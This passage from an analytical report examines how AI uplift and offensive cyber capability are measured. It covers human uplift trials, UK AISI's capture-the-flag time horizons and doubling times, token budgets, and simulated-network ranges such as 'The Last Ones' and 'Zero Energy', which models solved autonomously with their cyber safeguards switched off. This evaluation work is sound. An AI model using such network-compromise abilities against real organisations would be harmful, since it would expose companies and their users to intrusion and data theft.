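However, Sperisen and colleagues operated the agent themselves rather than repeating the trial with novices. Their prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, but the researchers sometimes had to step in when a process got stuck. Their claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is a plausible inference, since the agent did nearly all the work, but it would take another trial to find out how many novices would manage it. The target systems also had no active defenders.

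The effect of AI may not change as abruptly in biology as in cyber security. An agent can carry out a simulated cyber attack from beginning to end, so the user's lack of skill hardly matters, but someone still has to do the physical work in a laboratory unless machines can take it over. However, the models' errors in assembling DNA were in planning and analysis, and newer models have done much better on tests of DNA design. A repeat of Active Site's trial with current models could well find a larger effect on assembling DNA.

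Active Site responds to the objection by proposing to repeat such trials regularly. It regards its results as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later results, and suggests extending the method to other people, such as PhD students, and to other skills, such as making chemicals. More trials would be expensive, but a second one could avoid some of the first one's mistakes. The researchers now know roughly how often novices succeed with only the internet, so they could choose tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy to reveal a difference.

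Policymakers should be much quicker to discard an old trial that found little uplift than one that found a lot. The next model may provide more uplift, so a reassuring result goes out of date quickly. A finding of large uplift remains a warning because later models are unlikely to be less capable, although better safeguards could reduce the help the public gets from them.

Trials are also needed to show whether higher scores on faster tests, such as UK AISI's long-form tasks, mean that more people can do the work. It would be sensible to use the faster tests on every model and run a trial when scores have risen a lot.

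### The American draft guidance

The US centre, CAISSI, has begun to address how evaluators should measure uplift. Its initial draft guidance, NIST SP 2400-801, dates from November 2026 and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

The centre had earlier drafted guidance on tests that software can run and mark without human participants. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 and said the aim was to encourage voluntary adoption of consistent practices. Uplift studies need separate guidance because most of their difficulties come from using human participants.

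The trials published in 2026 differed in their methods and reporting, so there is much to standardise. Active Site's novices used models without biological filters, while half of RAND's participants with AI encountered refusals. Active Site counted only people who completed three tasks, while the computer-based study averaged scores across many questions. UK AISI reported an odds ratio without the success rates behind it. Publishing the number of people and the success rate in each group would fix this last problem.

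## Cyber tasks graded by human experience and human time

In its headline cyber results, UK AISI labels each task with the experience a person would need to complete it and the time an expert would take. Its biology results instead compare a model's score with the average score of a group of experts. Because the cyber labels describe only the task, completing an "expert-level" task doesn't mean a model has outperformed an expert, and many experts may find the task routine.

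The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. The model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. This takes skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. UK AISI calls the collection its narrow suite because each task is self-contained. It runs multi-step network simulations separately.

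### Four levels of difficulty

UK AISI defines four levels of task difficulty in the glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the number of tasks at each level in a set of 70 that the institute uses for comparisons with older models.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the set of 70 |
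|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines apprentice level as less than one year of experience in its summary, but as one to three years in its glossary. The July 2026 post also uses one to three years, so the summary is probably wrong. The summary's definition makes the progress from apprentice to expert tasks look slightly greater than it was.

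The years of experience describe the person UK AISI has in mind when it grades a task. The institute doesn't report having people with one, five and ten years of experience attempt the tasks to see where each group starts to fail. In such a test, a talented student might solve some expert tasks, and some veterans might fail tasks outside their speciality. UK AISI defines an expert as someone with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence, and counts someone who specialises in one area, such as a ransomware developer, as a practitioner. A task that needs very deep knowledge of a single area could therefore reasonably be graded at either level.

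### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. The best models reached just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. A 50% average could mean that a model always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. The second kind of model would be much more useful to an attacker, who could run it ten times on a task and almost always succeed at least once.

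Progress on expert tasks started later but was faster. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's scores on expert tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It's unclear why Mythos Preview scored lower here than in UK AISI's own post. All four percentages would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each, and UK AISI also made five attempts in its Mythos Preview evaluation. If so, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview out of 105 attempts each, which is far too few to say which is better, and both had at least 17 more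 successes than GPT-5.4.

Higher token limits may explain part of the rise since early 2025. For the Mythos Preview evaluation, UK AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks, but only 2.5 million on easier ones. If earlier models were also limited to 2.5 million tokens on expert tasks, some might have solved a few of those tasks with a higher limit.

UK AISI hasn't published a human score for the expert tasks, so it's unclear whether 73% is better or worse than experienced professionals would score.

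### How a time horizon works

Experience and time are different measures of difficulty. Searching a large program for a simple mistake may take days but need little skill, while a veteran may spot in ten minutes an obscure flaw that a beginner would never find. Time has the advantage that evaluators can measure it directly.

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. UK AISI took the method from METR, a research non-profit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed it with about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. It works as follows:

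1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the researchers record how long the successful attempts took. They combine the times with a geometric mean, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task several times (about eight in this study). Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
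4. They read off the length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%.
5. They plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling covers the same distance. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. That ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50%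 horizons.

A 12-minute horizon refers to tasks that take human experts 12 minutes, not to how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in that time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the narrow suite.

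UK AISI now focuses on the 80% horizon, which is a sensible choice for judging whether people can rely on a model. It may understate the threat from an attacker who can fail without being noticed. A model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time, if its failures are independent. (They often won't be, since a model may fail every time for the same reason.)

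### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon, the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete as measured by the time humans need for them, was doubling every eight months. At a 50% success rate, the horizon had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, the institute made a new internal estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months at an 80% success rate, which it published in May.

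If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. A one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in two years at the slower rate and to about 35 hours at the faster one.

Some of the drop from eight months in November to 4.7 months in February probably comes from changes in what UK AISI measured, rather than from faster progress. The published chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to 2023, while the 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The November chart also relied entirely on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people, whereas, according to the May 2026 post, the institute had timed people on over a third of the tasks. The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model moves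 it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. UK AISI can't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also can't measure their horizons precisely, because the models hardly failed on the longest tasks, and without failures a curve can't show where success drops off. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once UK AISI removed the token limit. METR (2026) observes more generally that many benchmarks tied to human ability stop being useful once models get very good.

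Others have applied METR's method to hacking. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes his earlier finding that time horizons doubled about every five months across five benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that involved ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The most recent frontier models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours and were also above both of its trend lines, according to the passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*.

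| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where the human times come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | Experts' estimates |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | Over a third measured, the rest estimated |
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times | Largely AI estimates |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | Ten professionals took part |
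| Kwa and colleagues, software, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 148 of 169 tasks measured |

The estimates since 2024 agree fairly well on how fast the horizon is growing but differ widely on its length. At a 50% success rate, Peters put the horizon of the best mid-2025 models at six minutes, and UK AISI put it at over an hour. Kwa and colleagues explain that this can happen because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models. A suite with unusually hard tasks therefore lowers every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate much the same. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their trend than in any one model's horizon, and it seems wise to read UK AISI's figures the same way.

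### Estimated times and measured times

Errors in the time estimates leave the slope unchanged only if they affect all tasks by the same percentage. If experts overestimate the length of every task by 50%, every horizon is 50% too long, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time does change if the percentage error grows with the length of the task.

Errors in experts' estimates of task length can change the measured doubling time even when the models are the same. Suppose the true horizon rises from 30 minutes to four hours in two years, which is three doublings, or one every eight months. If experts estimate short tasks correctly but say that long tasks take twice as long as they really do, the latest model's horizon comes out at about eight hours, which makes four doublings, or one every six months. If they instead say that long tasks take half as long as they do, the horizon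 comes out at two hours and the doubling time at 12 months.

Something similar happened with real data, but the errors were in the short tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems with human times estimated by annotators. The annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems took METR's contractors. This made weaker models' horizons too short, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

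Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, because few experts will spend two days on a test. UK AISI has only a few human attempts for its six longest tasks and warns that its estimates could be too high or too low. The January 2026 version of METR's task suite had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The most recent part of each trend, which officials most want to know about, therefore depends most on guesses.

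Measured times also have weaknesses. METR's method uses only successful attempts, and on the two collections that contain its longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 tries. If one person in five can finish a task and does it in two hours, it counts as a two-hour task, even though most skilled people would fail. A 50% success rate is therefore more impressive than it sounds, since METR's own experts managed about the same overall. The method also can't assign a time to a task that nobody finishes. The harder challenges that Sperisen and colleagues gave to AI agents have this problem, because almost nobody in RAND's trial completed them.

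The measured horizon also depends heavily on whom the researchers time. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's internal software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar network is probably more like the contractor, while an insider is more like the maintainer. A one-hour horizon based on outsiders' times could be a few minutes if based on insiders' times.

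Hacking contests are an inexpensive source of data on how long people take to solve cyber tasks. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a live contest between AI agents and 8,129 human teams. The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one task. The paper also calculates a time horizon for the AI, using the times of the top 1% of human teams. Using such fast teams shortens the horizon. But teams averaged more than two players, so an hour of a team's time could represent several hours of work.

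Peters's six-minute horizon may be too low for a related reason. He used the human times from one benchmark, Cybench, as his main anchor when estimating times for other hacking challenges. In the discussion of his *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), he agreed with a reader that the Cybench times weren't very comparable with others, and he thought this could help explain why his horizons were so much lower than METR's.

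### How a token limit changes the trend

UK AISI's 4.7-month estimate comes from attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens. A model uses tokens to read, reason and issue commands, so the limit caps how much work it can do. UK AISI kept the limit constant to compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around four hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

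UK AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a person would need, and found that the two rise roughly in proportion. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore hardly affects the short tasks but cuts off many attempts at the long ones. Many of the resulting failures show only that the model ran out of tokens, not that it lacked skill.

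A fixed token limit makes the trend look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A slope 60% steeper would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth in a year. This is only an illustration, because the two trends cover different periods and UK AISI doesn't give a doubling time for the larger budget.

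The July figures are less reliable than they look. The longest task in the May suite was 12 hours, so unless UK AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour horizon is extrapolated beyond the data. The two-hour figure is also puzzling, because Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Failures on shorter tasks could pull the fitted curve down, or the figure may be for a different model, but UK AISI doesn't say.

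METR suggests that evaluators can use the raw score if a larger budget barely changes it, but need a measure that accounts for the budget if the score changes a lot. Scores on cyber tasks clearly change a lot with budget, and UK AISI now recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets.

The larger budget is also closer to what an attacker would use. In its July comparison of open-weight models, UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2 and 50 million about $43, which anyone who would otherwise pay a skilled hacker for a day's work can afford. The 2.5-million-token trend is useful for checking whether progress is speeding up, but results at the highest budget tested are more useful to a security official who wants to know what models can do today.

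As of late October 2026, UK AISI's index of posts listed nothing newer on doubling times, so the published trend seems to end before GPT-6 Astra.

### What a narrow suite leaves out

UK AISI says its narrow tasks cover only some of the skills that real attacks require. A capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, and finding the flag confirms that the model has solved it. Real attackers don't know whether a system has a usable weakness, and may have to decide after a week whether to keep looking.

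In METR's work on software, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. A suite of tidy tasks may therefore overstate what models can do in practice while still giving a fair idea of how fast they are improving.

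UK AISI's cyber trend also resembles the one in software. The institute calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The similarity supports the cyber trend, because METR uses different tasks and human completion times. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because both suites consist of well-defined problems with automatic scoring.

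Averages over a suite can also hide tasks on which models got worse. Across the suites UK AISI examined for its July post, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A different selection of tasks could therefore give a noticeably different trend, especially among the longest tasks, of which there are only six.

David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI agents to attack its clients' systems, told Axios that existing tests measure "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Armadin had decided by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were useless, after its agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in saying so, and Armadin's conclusion doesn't directly cover UK AISI's suite, which isn't public. But the institute's own results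 show the same ceiling effect, and it is responding with harder simulated networks, some with active defences.

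## Simulated networks that test a whole cyber attack

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a long sequence of actions, as an attacker inside a company would. In 2025, models mostly failed on UK AISI's ranges. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one in every run they finished. The comparison with human experts is much weaker than in biology, because it uses an estimate of how long an expert would take.

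### What a range adds to single tasks

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute began building ranges. A typical capture-the-flag challenge has at most a handful of machines, which are all visible to each other and usually run Linux. It has few false leads and little to explore. A range can have several operating systems and separate network segments, with useful information scattered among them. The model has to plan, backtrack from dead ends, and recognise when something it found in one part of the network would help in another.

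A model also has to recover from its mistakes, because each step depends on earlier ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing a step each time it tries. With one try per step, it would finish fewer than one attack in a thousand (0.8³²). If it notices each failure and tries once more, it would complete 96% of steps and finish 27% of attacks. With a third try, it would finish 77% of attacks. Persistence can therefore make a large difference in a range, even when the model's hacking skill stays the same. The example is simplified, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason.

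Good ranges are hard to build. According to Ghanem, software that generates them automatically tends to lose the connections between different parts of the network, such as a document on one machine that describes another. Many commercial ranges are meant for training people and allow only a narrow set of actions. The engineers who could build better ones are often busy defending real networks.

### The first results, in 2025

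UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models were getting better at capturing the easiest flag but rarely captured the other two. The institute concluded that models still struggled with realistic attacks that require success at several stages.

It tested each flag in isolation, so a model that failed the first could still try the second. The chance of capturing all three in a row would have been even lower. The report doesn't give results for the other six flags.

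In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box entered AI teams against 403 human teams in a contest it ran, a rare direct comparison with people on multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans, but that humans far outperformed them on the final multi-step ones. Hack The Box publicised the result while promoting its own range for testing AI, though the result is consistent with UK AISI's. The contest is now too old to be good evidence about current models.

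### The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with four segments and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which evaluators group into nine milestones to score partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). It may be the same as the nine-flag range from 2025, which the earlier report doesn't name.

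Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model UK AISI tested. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

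In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of how it would handle industrial systems.

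Both versions are publicly named "Mythos Preview", so a score under that name means little without a date. UK AISI points out that a later version of a model can noticeably change estimates of what the best AI can do, even if the developer hasn't announced a new release.

### What ten runs can show

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed in the long run. A common way to find the range of plausible success rates is the Wilson interval:

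[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from 31% to 83%.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
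| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | above 74% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | above 76% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If both versions were equally good and completed about half their attempts, a gap of at least three completions would still appear about a quarter of the time. The scores on The Last Ones alone therefore don't establish that the newer version was better, but its success on Cooling Tower is further reason to think it was.

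Even the April milestone doesn't clearly separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, which also had ten attempts and completed none. If the two models were equally likely to finish, all three completions would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more informative here because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

The Wilson interval is especially useful when every attempt succeeds. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 100% with no uncertainty. Wilson's lower limit for a perfect record is n ÷ (n + 1.96²), which in this case is 12 ÷ 15.84, or about 76%.

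All these intervals apply only to repeated attempts at the same network. A model that completes The Last Ones 60% of the time might always or never complete a different network of similar size. More attempts at one network can't show how the model would do on others, so evaluators need more networks.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far. The institute had spent five months building the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. To succeed, a model has to obtain a credential for the main administrator account in the research part of the network.

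The Last Ones has a route to the target planted by its designers. Zero Energy's designers deliberately left this out and added stronger security controls. UK AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

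GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The costs are estimates based on OpenAI's public prices. Many news outlets put the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in their headlines, as in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

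The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. Press accounts don't give the number of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, but even if it had only three, the chance that all three failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's rather than GPT-6.2 Astra's would be 1 in 455 if the models were equally good. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself a strong model, with the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

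### A head start and no defenders

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. They could reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside, though they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". In the next version, UK AISI will isolate parts of the network more strongly and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

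The mistake matters most for judging whether a model could break into a company from the internet, which the runs can't show. They still give evidence of what a model could do after an employee's computer had been compromised, and The Last Ones also starts inside the network. The comparison between models is probably still valid too, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and failed.

Other conditions also made the attack easier:

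- UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to incidents.
- Some Windows security features were off, because they worked poorly in the kind of simulation UK AISI used.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Some conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It also had no real users and none of the neglected old systems found in real companies. Attackers can often exploit both, so a larger, messier network isn't necessarily safer.

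UK AISI said its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. It argued that better scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and that the new behaviour suggests the models can do more than the test revealed. This is reasonable as a claim about the models' abilities. But a faulty router and the absence of a security team both raised the score of 12 out of 12, so it should not be read as a minimum success rate against real companies.

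Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's cyber skills, suggests that the missing defenders are important. Average success on short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but on tasks in evading detection it hardly changed, from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy measured skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not in evading detection.

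Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. Yet the model solved Zero Energy, which UK AISI calls a hardened network, every time. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular may have given the model less time or a worse starting position. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, it's safer to say only that the model can defeat some hardened networks.

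### The reading of the National Cyber Security Centre

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh nevertheless thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Haigh bases this judgement on the Zero Energy result and the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and no range measured it. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which is a good reason to take the judgement seriously despite the test's flaws.

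Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that he also said such attacks would be detectable, but that detection only helps if the defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. If a company's security staff are away from six in the evening until nine the next morning, they would miss nearly all of a run that began when they left.

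The NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It wants them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and monitor continuously for signs of an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

Haigh doesn't expect companies' safeguards to restrict access to these skills for long. UK AISI has found that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, so he expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Four to six months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would be January to March 2027.

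### Where are the human experts?

UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. In its posts about the range, it doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure or mention any expert who attempted the attack. The institute has timed experts on some of its single tasks, but it leaves ranges out of its time horizons because it had only two in May.

An obvious way to estimate the time for a range is to add up the times for its 32 steps. If UK AISI did this, the 20 hours would describe an expert who goes smoothly from each step to the next. A real expert might spend a day on a false lead, or never finish. A sum of step times leaves out planning and recovery from error, which are the main reasons to use a range.

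Press accounts of Zero Energy give no human completion time, measured or estimated. This makes sense because the designers had planted no route, so they had no list of steps whose times they could add up. They may not have known whether the range had a solution. Diario TI, citing another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. This review is the closest thing to a human comparison, but reviewing a design is a different task from attacking a running network for two days, and the router mistake may not have been visible in the design.

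The results therefore can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than a human expert at this kind of attack. Skilled professionals might also have found a way in every time, or most of them might have failed. The model's median time of 15.4 hours is impressive only if a person would need much longer, such as a month. Its cost of $168 is easier to interpret, because almost any professional would charge more than that for a day's work.

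A proper human baseline would be feasible. Ten experts spending 20 hours each on The Last Ones would take 200 hours, slightly more than the 175 hours of expert work behind ABC-Bench, the biology test described earlier. It would also add little to the five months that UK AISI spent building Zero Energy. Finding the experts would be the harder part. Ghanem observed that much of the work in a realistic attack is very boring, so the hobbyists who enjoy capture-the-flag contests may not want to do it.

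### Five months to build, solved at first use

UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, according to Engadget. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the institute had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress during the year, and progress still outpaced them.

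The range's timing made this more likely. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. If UK AISI had only just finished the range, it began work around June, a month after it reported that the best models were completing The Last Ones in 3 to 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, when UK AISI would still have been building the range. So a model that could solve the range was probably on sale about two months before the range was ready.

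The phrase "solved at first use" needs a small qualification, because a faulty router made the range slightly different from the one UK AISI had designed. With a working router, the range might have remained unsolved for longer. But the institute was surprised mainly by the models' ability to do original security research, which the faulty router doesn't explain.

Completion rates on Zero Energy went from zero for a model released in July to 100% for one released in September. Completion rates can therefore show that models crossed a threshold in between, but not how far they had been from it or how far past it they are now. Partial scores, like the step counts on The Last Ones, would help measure how close the earlier models came. Time and cost help compare models that complete the range. Both Astra models have perfect records, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about 64% less time and cost about 61%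 less than the other.

UK AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. In May, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND argued that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. Zero Energy partly did this by including automated protection. A range with a working security team would stay difficult for longer, because evaluators could strengthen the defence without designing a new network. It would also provide a kind of human comparison, since a model would have to get past human defenders to succeed.

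## Comparing models with each other instead of with people

CAISI mostly compares models with other models. In May 2026 it began to express the result as a lag, which is how long ago the best American models were as good as the model being tested. By this measure and similar ones from UK AISI, the best open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026.

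CAISI compares models with each other partly because its tasks, as listed by NIST, include assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition in AI. Officials would learn little about whether China is catching up from a finding that both countries' models outperform a virologist.

UK AISI instead uses the lag as a rough guide to how long network defenders have before anyone can download an open-weight model with skills that only the best closed models have today. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release.

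### One score from many tests

Raw test scores are hard to sum up because the overall gap between two models depends on how much each test counts. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking listed the model's scores on eight tests. The model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5 by 33.5 percentage points on one set of hacking challenges and by half a point on a test of general knowledge. It beat GPT-5 by about a point on one set of mathematics problems.

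CAISI now combines the results with item response theory, the method from exam design that RAND applied to biology tests. An appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of how all the models did on all the tasks. It then plots ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings:

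new odds = old odds × 10^(extra points ÷ 400).

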